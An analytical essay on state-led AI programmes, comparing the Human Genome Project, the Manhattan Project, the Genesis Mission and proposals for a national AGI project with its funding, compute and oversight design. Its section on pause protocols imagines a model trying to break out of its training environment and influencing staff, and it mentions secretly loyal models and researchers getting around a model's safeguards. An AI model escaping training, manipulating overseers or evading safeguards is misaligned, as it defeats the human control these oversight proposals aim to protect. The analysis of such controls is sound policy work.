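The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. The US Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health led it. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and later China did part of the work, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for most of the British part. The project's scientists worked carefully and slowly, cutting the DNA into large pieces, mapping where each piece belonged and then reading the pieces one at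 a time.

By early 1998 the publicly funded laboratories had finished only a few per cent of the sequence. In May the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which made sequencing machines, announced that a new company would sequence the whole genome in three years for about $300 million. The company, soon named Celera, did not map the genome first. It broke the entire genome into millions of overlapping fragments, read them with hundreds of new machines and used a large computer to fit them back together.

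The public project sped up almost at once. The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding within days. By October the American leaders had moved the planned completion date from 2005 to 2003, and the following spring they promised a rough draft by 2000. They also concentrated the work in a few big centres and bought many of the same machines, which Perkin-Elmer sold to both sides. In June 2000 President Clinton announced the two drafts together at the White House. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, although about 8% of the genome was too repetitive for the technology of the time, and researchers did not finish sequencing it until 2022.

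Better machines would have brought some of this speed anyway. But the public leaders kept to their old schedule for eight years, then changed it twice in the year after Venter's announcement, and competition probably had a significant influence on those changes. Celera's own speed is harder to judge because it used the public data in its assembly, so nobody knows how well its method would have worked without that data.

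The two sides differed most over who could use the results. Under rules agreed in Bermuda in 1996, the public laboratories posted any stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. Celera sold access to companies by subscription. Academics could see its data for free, but Celera limited how much they could download and barred them from sharing it.

These restrictions reduced later work on the genes they covered. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She found 20 to 30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes, and the gap persisted after the public project had sequenced them too. This is a large effect, given that Celera's restrictions lasted at most two years for any gene. The state's great advantage here was that it could give the sequence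 away, but it was complacent until it had a rival.

In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Coral prefers the Human Genome Project to the atomic bomb programme as a model for AI. It is certainly a more attractive model, but publishing AI models carries a risk that publishing DNA sequences did not, because someone could use a model to break into a hospital's computers the day it was released. A public AI project that followed the Bermuda rules would publish its model weights every day. Guarding against misuse or theft would require secrecy closer to that of Los Alamos.

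### Is AI like the bomb?

American officials openly compare AI development to the building of the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and she thinks this comparison has won out over more than fifty others. People draw opposite conclusions from it, with some wanting to race and others to regulate. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes growing calls for a state-led effort to beat China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that the head of the United Nations wanted an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

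The Manhattan Project had a clear goal. Groves knew what he had to deliver, and the test in New Mexico settled whether he had done it. The Congressional Research Service lists clarity of goal as one of two critical differences between the Manhattan and Apollo programmes and American energy research since the 1973 oil crisis, which has a poorer reputation. Energy officials wanted power that was clean, cheap and secure, and these aims often conflicted. The other difference is that the government itself used what the two older programmes built, while new energy technology has to sell to private buyers. The programmes above also differed in how clear their goals were, since the bomb and the genome had endpoints that outsiders could check, and "machine intelligence" did not. Four or five cases prove little, but AI clearly belongs with the programmes that lacked such an endpoint. Lawfare similarly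 argues that the bomb had a single use, whereas leadership in AI means being ahead in many. A government could make AGI the goal, but experts disagree about what would count as AGI, and a lab that reached it would have strong reasons to continue.

The bomb's scarce inputs were enriched uranium and plutonium. The US government paid for the only plants that made them, and a later law gave it ownership of all such material. AI needs advanced chips, data centres and a few thousand very good researchers, and companies have nearly all of them. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) makes the same point about money and intellectual property. A South China Morning Post article argues more harshly that Washington has gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant" in AI.

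The US government still has some power over the companies whose computers it rents. It controls chip exports and could try to claim computing time under the Defense Production Act. Some researchers want to control chips much as governments control uranium, because only a few companies can make the best ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies that draw lessons from nuclear history, reports two problems with this. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they give off no radiation. And a thief who copies a model's weights no longer needs the chips that trained it, whereas one who steals a bomb design still has to build a uranium plant.

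The third difference, and probably the largest in practice, is that AI has civilian buyers. Groves had none, so he never had to think about price, convenience or competitors. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against the analogy on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy like electricity. A state project that kept its models secret would lose the sales that now help pay for new ones and the users who find faults. If it tried to sell them, officials would have to guess what customers want, and the Fifth Generation failed at that.

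The historian Adam Tooze argues that private money makes AI harder to stop. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In his Financial Times column, he argues that the bomb was a model of state industrial policy, while AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. He also finds comparing AI to the bomb too comforting, because people who make the comparison know that the nuclear arms race has not so far ended in catastrophe.

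Gibbons accepts one parallel between nuclear weapons and AI, which is that a single person can make a decision affecting millions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a lab can decide to release a model. But she cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful capability to the general public. The danger from a released model comes later and from many users, so controlling the person who decides to release it is not enough.

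Defenders of the analogy have several replies. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are talent and steady research funding. Talent is a fair lesson, but steady funding is an odd one to draw from a project whose budget rose sharply and then collapsed within five years. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that the physicists' reasons for making a weapon they feared sound very much like those of today's AI developers, and concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. None of the three differences weakens this comparison, because it concerns how people behave in a race rather than who pays them.

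The best reply comes from Hatz, who concedes the differences but argues that most of the studies don't need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid and use the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments can consider radical ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord draws on one security failure, the Soviet spying at Los Alamos, to argue against leaving AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. If secrets leaked even from a fenced town in the desert, rivals would probably stay close behind a secret AI project too, and the leader would have little time to spend on safety.

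Her argument justifies studying the Manhattan Project but not copying it. DuPont's contract would be the easiest part to reuse. The company ran the work, while the state paid the costs, owned the results and took the legal risk. Even that contract would need different terms today, because DuPont could work for a fee of one dollar while it had nylon and explosives to sell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be handing over their main business.

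## The Genesis Mission and why state programmes choose different research

The Genesis Mission is an American government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the Manhattan Project had to build a new weapon, whereas Genesis researchers mostly apply existing AI to physics, biology and engineering.

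### How the programme works

At the launch, the Department of Energy (2025) set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Nobody has agreed on how to measure that, and counting papers or patents would reward quantity. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists some narrower targets that are easier to check: quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years.

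The energy secretary is responsible for building and running the programme's computing platform, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the programme.

The platform should eventually connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and rented cloud computing with federal data, AI models and robotic laboratories. A chemist might want a better way to extract rare-earth metals from American ore, as one Genesis team does. A model trained on chemical data would predict which molecules might bind to the metals, a supercomputer would simulate the most promising ones, and a robotic laboratory would make and test a few. The results would go back into the model for the next round. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, could run much of this loop overnight.

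Besides computers, the government mainly contributes data. NASA alone has more than 150 petabytes from telescopes and spacecraft for the programme to analyse. But much federal data isn't ready for AI, and Gil admitted in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) that preparing it would take "a huge amount of effort".

Companies supply advanced models and software. Trump's order requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements on joint research, data and model sharing, ownership of inventions and vetting of outside users. According to Wilkinson, companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, and the programme's consortium has grown to about 70 organisations. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) mentions $40 million in cloud and AI credits from Microsoft and $50 million in access to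 IBM's quantum computers. Such gifts probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and researchers who get used to a supplier's tools may later pay for them.

### The projects and the money

The Department of Energy announced its first large group of projects, 278 in all, on 22 July 2026, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Companies take part much more often than they lead, and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The department called the response its largest ever but gave no number. Huxiu reports more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6% succeeded.

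The projects cover nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and basic science. *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE's First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science* (Agarwal) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that will make it easier to combine data from the largest astronomy experiments and a University of Utah team that studies how clouds produce rain. The biggest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Its members want to use AI to halve both the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

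The other 277 teams were to receive between $500,000 and $750,000 each for nine months of work, or roughly $140 million to $210 million in all. They had only been selected to begin negotiations, and the department could still withdraw.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that the department added 12 larger projects and a few small ones in October, for a total of 297. Researchers in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help engineer hardier crops. A fusion company will build a digital copy of its experimental machine to simulate and improve operations. The department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but the projects are more modest than the name suggests.

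Officials have announced several sums, some of which overlap.

| Sum | What it is for | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | AI projects, mainly at national laboratories, and early work on the platform | Announced in December 2025 |
| $293 million | The call for proposals of March 2026 | 278 projects selected in July |
| $159 million | 12 larger projects | Announced in October |
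| Over $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Origin of the money unclear |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other help from companies | Promised |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027 | Both chambers of Congress refused |
| $467.8 million | Senate draft for Genesis-related work in 2027 | Not yet law |

The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from many agencies, but does not break down the total. Agarwal, who works for an association of research universities, could not tell where the money would come from. Some of it may be money the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway.

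Even the largest of these sums is small next to what a frontier lab spends. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as promising roughly $800 billion for compute. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, about 170 times the Senate's figure for Genesis. The Senate's money would have to pay for scientists and experiments as well as computers.

### Does the government train frontier models?

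Trump's order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models trained on data from one field, such as protein structures or the behaviour of materials, and are of little use outside it. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million of the first awards, some of which support such models, in December 2025. Anthropic would spend that amount in under four hours at the rate above.

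Gil's ambitions go somewhat further. According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), he listed "scientifically-tailored frontier models" as one measure of the programme's progress, and he wants a new generation of AI supercomputers. A team could tailor such a model by training a company's existing model further on scientific data, which needs much less compute than training one from scratch. There is no public evidence that any Genesis team is training a general-purpose model to match those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

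The Genesis Mission is state-led research that relies on private frontier models. The government chooses the problems, provides data and laboratories, and pays many of the scientists, but the companies decide what the next general model will be good at. Researchers' access to a model also depends on its supplier's relations with the government. When the export-control order took Fable 5 offline in June, a laboratory that relied on it would have had to stop its experiments or find another model.

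After a year the results are mostly organisational. Officials have unveiled the platform, selected teams and signed up partners. Gil said in October that the winners of the larger awards had "already demonstrated what is possible", but he named no discovery in that statement. The small projects chosen in July can't complete their nine months before April 2027, so it is too early to judge the science.

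### The objection to nine-month grants

Huxiu reports that some unnamed scientists think nine months is too short for basic research. A team that needs further funding has good reason to choose a problem with a quick, presentable answer. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about one project in ten to reach the next stage.

The Department of Energy designed the small grants as a trial. Successful teams can compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years, a normal length for a research grant, and the department plans a second competition for new applicants in fiscal 2027. A short trial lets the department drop weak ideas cheaply, which the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project could not easily do.

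However, the trial is shorter than it looks. Teams selected on 22 July have to apply for the larger grants by 17 December, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). That gives them less than five months, and they will spend part of it negotiating the award. This may be long enough to show that an AI tool speeds up an existing calculation, but it is probably too short for a physicist to get results from testing a new theory.

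Scientists also worry about where the money comes from. *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-writing company's blog, says nuclear physicists learned in March that their budgets would fall by about a third because the department was moving money to AI. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

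A similar dispute concerns the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, describes a hearing at which members of Congress cited a Nature article alleging that about $1.5 billion of the foundation's money was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios replied that the White House doesn't choose individual proposals, and he referred questions about allocation to the foundation. His reply didn't answer the allegation. If the reports are right, Genesis has partly changed which research the government funds without adding much to total funding.

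### Research without customers

Companies eventually have to earn back what they spend on research. Frontier labs sell general-purpose models and coding tools, so they have a strong reason to improve their models at work that many customers will pay for. The Energy Department can pay for research whose results would have very few buyers. Its nuclear security agency wants AI that can trace debris from a nuclear explosion to its source, and health officials want models for hundreds of rare subtypes of childhood cancer.

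Not depending on sales therefore favours specialised scientific abilities over general ones, but its effect on safety is less certain. A state programme need not release a model early to beat a competitor, and it could pay for safety research that no customer would buy. But officials would have to choose to fund that research, and none of the 18 challenges the White House described in July is about keeping advanced AI under human control. Revenue doesn't determine everything companies do, either. Google DeepMind gave away its predictions of protein structures, and the frontier labs do a good deal of safety research on their own models.

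Governments can also wait longer for results. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor". A long timeline suits supercomputers, scientific instruments and large datasets, which take years to build and help many later projects. It would also suit slow safety research, such as working out how a model arrives at its answers.

In practice, the department often plans over a much shorter period. Congress sets its budget a year at a time, and in late November 2026 the department was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December. Anthropic had large cash reserves and could plan further ahead. The Manhattan Project had unlimited money for only a few years, and Genesis has a ten-year goal without the money to match, so neither is good evidence that states fund research patiently.

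### Weapons work and secrecy

The Genesis challenges include faster design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, and new materials for the nuclear stockpile. A company might do this work under contract but would be very unlikely to start it without a government request. Security missions lead state programmes to research simulation, materials and sensors, and lead intelligence agencies to research hacking.

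These missions could help safety because weapons laboratories have long experience of testing devices that must never go off by accident, and their scientists can judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. But an agency that wants to use a dangerous ability has less reason to train it out of a model. Outsiders can't tell how much of Genesis is security work without a breakdown of the $5 billion, and there is little public evidence on whether careful habits from nuclear engineering carry over to AI.

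Government researchers can use some classified data that most companies may not see, including decades of records from nuclear weapons work. But classification also reduces the number of people who can take part and slows the exchange of results, which usually holds back progress. Secrecy can improve safety by keeping a dangerous method from spreading, but it also stops outsiders from checking a claim that a model is safe or learning from another team's accident.

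Most Genesis research is probably unclassified, given that universities lead about 60% of the projects chosen in July. The programme is therefore weak evidence of how a mostly secret AI project would perform. Los Alamos is better evidence because its work was secret, and its secrets still reached the Soviet Union.

### Contracts and salaries

The department opened its main call in March, took small-project applications until 1 May and announced the winners on 22 July. Frontier labs released several new models in those four months. Teams applying for the larger awards also had to include a national laboratory and a company, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. A manager at OpenAI can move researchers to a new problem in an afternoon, without asking a partner institution or amending a grant.

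Procurement rules therefore favour projects with steps a team can describe in advance and results reviewers will recognise, and discourage the quick changes of direction that training a frontier model requires. Genesis avoids some of the delay by using companies' models, because a team can switch to a newer model without a new competition.

Outside review and user vetting should catch some unsafe ideas before work begins. The rules are less helpful once a project is running. A team that notices strange behaviour in its AI agent may have no money or time in its plan to investigate, and may have an application due in December. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either in an AI programme.

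Pay also pushes the state towards using AI rather than inventing it. A researcher who can train a frontier model can earn far more at a private AI lab, partly in shares, than on a government salary. Contractors run most of the national laboratories and have more freedom over salaries than a federal agency, but they can't offer shares in a fast-growing AI company.

The department is responding by training people. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $96 million for early-career researchers, as well as a new graduate fellowship. The fellows will do research at national laboratories and with companies, and some will presumably stay with the companies.

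Low pay also affects safety research, because the people best able to test a frontier model could often build one. Some researchers may accept less money to work without product launch deadlines, but it is hard to say how many. The number can't be inferred from Genesis, because most of its teams need physicists, chemists and biologists who also understand AI, and few of them were choosing between a national laboratory and OpenAI.

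### Answering to Congress

Gil told Wilkinson, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress." He has to persuade both chambers to fund the programme, whereas a lab's chief executive has to persuade a few investors that a large training run will pay off. Both chambers refused the $1.2 billion request. Gil also wants a law making the programme permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), because a later president could cancel a programme that rests on an executive order.

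Dependence on Congress favours goals that voters readily understand, such as cures for childhood cancer and cheaper electricity. It probably also favours spreading the money, since hundreds of projects at 342 institutions will have more supporters in Congress than one enormous data centre. That is a reasonable way to fund science, but training a frontier model requires concentrating most of the money and chips in one place.

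Officials who would have to explain an AI accident at a hearing have a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep the accident quiet. They could face equally hostile questions about falling behind China. Which of these pressures most affects their decisions probably depends on how much Congress can see. The energy secretary's first yearly report on Genesis was due on 24 November 2026, but Trump's order requires it to go only to the president, through his science adviser and budget director.

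## Proposals for a single national project to build AGI

The Genesis Mission leaves the most capable general-purpose models to companies. In a centralised project, the state itself would direct the country's most advanced AI development, with the goal of building AGI. The American government has not publicly started such a project. In 2024, the idea went from a former lab researcher's essay to an official recommendation to Congress within five months.

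### Three versions of the idea

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to move slowly until something frightens them, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or proof that Chinese spies are inside the labs. Then they would act suddenly, as governments did over COVID-19 in March 2020. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

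Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than literal nationalisation. He notes that this would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear programme does, since contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner forecast, though some of his deadlines are still to come.

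The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made this the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders.

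Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy with its recommendation. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that "China is racing towards AGI". The public evidence for this claim is still weak, at least as it applies to the Chinese government.

A year later, the first item on the commission's list of recommendations was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Some members of Congress now want the Pentagon to watch for AGI, which would cost much less than building it. With Honor (2026), an organisation that works with veterans in Congress, lists proposals for the next defence bill that would add China's progress toward AGI to a yearly Pentagon report and make the department's chief AI officer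 responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised project could avoid causing a catastrophe. She announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay able to abandon the race if it judges this too hard, and plan from the beginning for what happens if it succeeds. The proposed project also has seven safety features.

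| Safety feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can dissent anonymously. |
| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. Longer pauses need more senior approval. |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approve or refuse large training runs and risky internal uses. |
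| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that the project follows its safety rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the builders track rivals and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and a coup by insiders. |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI. |
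| Automated research plan | The board limits how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research, and how much authority they get. |

The pause protocols are the most unusual part. For example, an engineer who sees a half-trained model trying to break out of its training environment would call one designated colleague, who would stop the run. He has had no contact with the model while on duty, so it has had no chance to influence him. The engineer might justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour and, if they find her concern credible, to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

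At major checkpoints, such as before training begins or before staff start using the model, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Two-thirds of the board, or some other supermajority, would have to agree. Long pauses would need senior approval because a saboteur could abuse the power to halt work. The larger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the rules would therefore delay AGI until researchers make the necessary breakthroughs.

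### Pooling compute without buying a company

The government could start a project without buying a lab. Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the state. Congress would fund the project, which could rent large blocks of data-centre time from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An imaginary lab called Ridgeway, for example, would license its training software to the project and lend it fifty researchers, and its competitors would do the same. The project would own the new model and guard its weights. Ridgeway's investors would keep their shares, and the company could keep selling its existing models.

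If Ridgeway refused, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act's allocation power to claim the compute Ridgeway needed. If this worked, Ridgeway would still exist as a company but couldn't build its next product. The threat alone might be enough to make Ridgeway agree to the merger, and Aschenbrenner himself puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he describes it.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that pooling existing chips would give a national project four or five times the compute of the largest existing American one. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would provide roughly one year of growth. The project would get this gain only once, and after that its compute could grow only as fast as factories made chips.

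However, labs already use much of this compute to answer customers' questions, and the customers' payments help to buy more. If the project took all of a lab's chips, the state would have to replace that income or let the lab fail. Leaving the lab enough chips to serve customers would give the project fewer to pool. The chips also differ, and software tuned for Nvidia's needs considerable work before it runs well on Google's. Google's own designs made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, according to Berg and Ho.

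### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year. Berg and Ho calculated in July 2025 that the same share would be about $122 billion. NASA spent twice that share of GDP at the peak of the Apollo programme.

| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of a $30.5 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled up | $122 billion | 0.4% |
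| Apollo programme at its peak, scaled up | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About $725 billion | 2.4% |
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |

Four companies are therefore spending six times as much per year as a new Manhattan Project would. Some of their money goes to foreign data centres and to computing unrelated to AI, but even if those uses took up half the total, the remainder would still be three times the project's yearly budget.

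For Congress, however, $122 billion would be an enormous commitment, about a hundred times the request in the last row, which both chambers refused. Even that would not buy a dominant position in AI. Anthropic's compute commitments alone come to about $80 billion a year if spread over a decade, so a project that bought its own computers and left the labs alone would have only about 1.5 times the budget of one lab.

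Berg and Ho estimate how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assume the Apollo share, $244 billion a year for three years, and spend 80% of it on hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year and 30% more in each later year. The chips then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed, and a less precise form of arithmetic doubles their output:

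0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Using the Manhattan Project's share instead would halve the estimate to about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. Berg and Ho also make a second estimate by adding up the AI chips that American companies were on course to own by the end of 2027. The total is equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹, around 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known in mid-2025. Epoch AI had previously considered whether companies could reach about that scale by 2030.

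Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the project could get it from gas plants already planned for 2027, or by requisitioning electricity under the Defense Production Act. Requisitioning is doubtful because the act no longer includes that authority, so the project would have to rely on priority orders and the allocation authority.

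Parts of this estimate are out of date. It assumed three years of heavy spending before the end of 2027, but a project that began now would have about one. Private spending has also grown so much that government money would make less difference. Adding $122 billion to $725 billion would buy at most 17% more compute, and less if chipmakers could not expand production and raised prices instead. When training runs grow fourfold a year, a 17% increase equals about six weeks of growth. Pooling the companies' chips may still provide about a year's growth, so the project's speed would depend far more on control of those chips than on the size of its budget.

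A single company may also reach the same scale without the state. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. That figure covers everything the company does, including serving customers, so it doesn't imply a training run as large as the one Berg and Ho describe. But it does suggest that their project would be only months ahead of the biggest lab.

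### Guarding the weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a national project, because careful development is pointless if a less careful government can steal the result. He doubts that any private company can resist China's intelligence services when stealing model weights is their top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year-long investigation, states that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Outsiders can't check a claim that broad, though it would be surprising if nobody had tried to penetrate the labs. The report also warns that Chinese-made parts in data centres would leave even a national project exposed.

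Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from than several, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help for each. But it would also be a more attractive target, so foreign intelligence services would attack earlier and try harder. If the project grew very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs did. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to protect the model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

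The state can also protect several labs at once. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump directed security agencies to help willing companies vet staff and protect data centres. A single project would have a clear advantage only if good enough protection were too scarce or too intrusive to provide at several sites, which Forethought admits is possible.

The project could lose some of its best people because of the security measures. Those Aschenbrenner lists include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Labs also employ many foreign-born researchers, and some would never get a clearance. The Washington Times reports that Republican senators asked the energy secretary to expel Chinese nationals from his department's laboratories because of the Genesis Mission, most of which is probably unclassified. The senators would probably want restrictions at least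 as strict for a secret AGI project.

Aschenbrenner expects researchers to join the project out of duty, and in a war many probably would. In peacetime, the few hundred people his plan needs also have the best offers elsewhere. As AI systems take over more of the research, losing some of these people would slow the project less, but fewer people would be left to notice that something was wrong.

### Ending the race between American labs

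Competition gives each lab a reason to cut corners on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping work and keep to it without falling behind another American lab.

Aschenbrenner believes that regulation can't substitute for a national project, because the hardest decisions will come too fast. He imagines a year in which AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. Safety tests give ambiguous results that three more months of work might settle, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The project's leaders couldn't rely on rules written in advance to decide what to do. He admits he isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he is confident that competing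 start-ups would do worse.

Forethought is more hopeful about regulation, which could stop labs from undercutting one another on safety while leaving them separate. It also expects some racing inside a single project, because teams compete for credit and computers. Competition can also improve safety, because companies publish research to look responsible, try to sell safer products, and have the expertise and motive to expose a competitor's mistakes.

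In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government then overreacted, but the weakness was discovered because people outside Anthropic could test the model. Nobody outside a secret project could test its models. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes auditors and dissent channels to fill this gap, but the auditors and dissenters would work for the organisation they were criticising. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of retaliation has often kept federal employees from using such channels.

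### Who would control it

Aschenbrenner argues for state control partly on the grounds that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. The United States relies on courts, Congress, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders to keep its nuclear weapons in check, rather than giving several companies their own arsenals. These safeguards have a far longer record than any lab's board.

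This is a serious argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but it is much less convincing as an argument for giving it to one government programme. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive planning a coup might not need the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. But a president or a project director could do without officers and officials for the same reason, and Aschenbrenner is counting on those people to refuse to take part.

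Power concentration is also Forethought's main objection. With several labs, several groups of experts might discover that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person. A single project would remove most of these groups. It would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay close attention to only a few projects. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than the state.

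Both Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse propose ways to limit this power. Forethought suggests a project that only trains and tests the underlying models. It would have to share versions close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board modeled on an existing agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five experts to that agency, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. The agency can only make recommendations, but the AI board could forbid a training run.

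Rules are a less reliable check on a government than competitors are, because officials can repeal or ignore a rule, but a competitor remains even when they find it inconvenient. For example, if the Supreme Court allowed it, a president might replace experts who had voted against a training run the president wanted.

Competition doesn't prevent every abuse either. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon moved its work to other companies within months. But Anthropic could sue, publish its reasons and keep most of its customers. A researcher who objected inside a classified project could resign but might go to prison for explaining why.

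Some people argue that the state should set up a good single project early because one is inevitable. Forethought doubts that it is. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two labs could each cover their costs. A greater threat to competition would be a lab that pulled far ahead by using AI to improve its own AI. To prevent that, the government could make the leading lab sell cheap access to models close to its best, or make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute.

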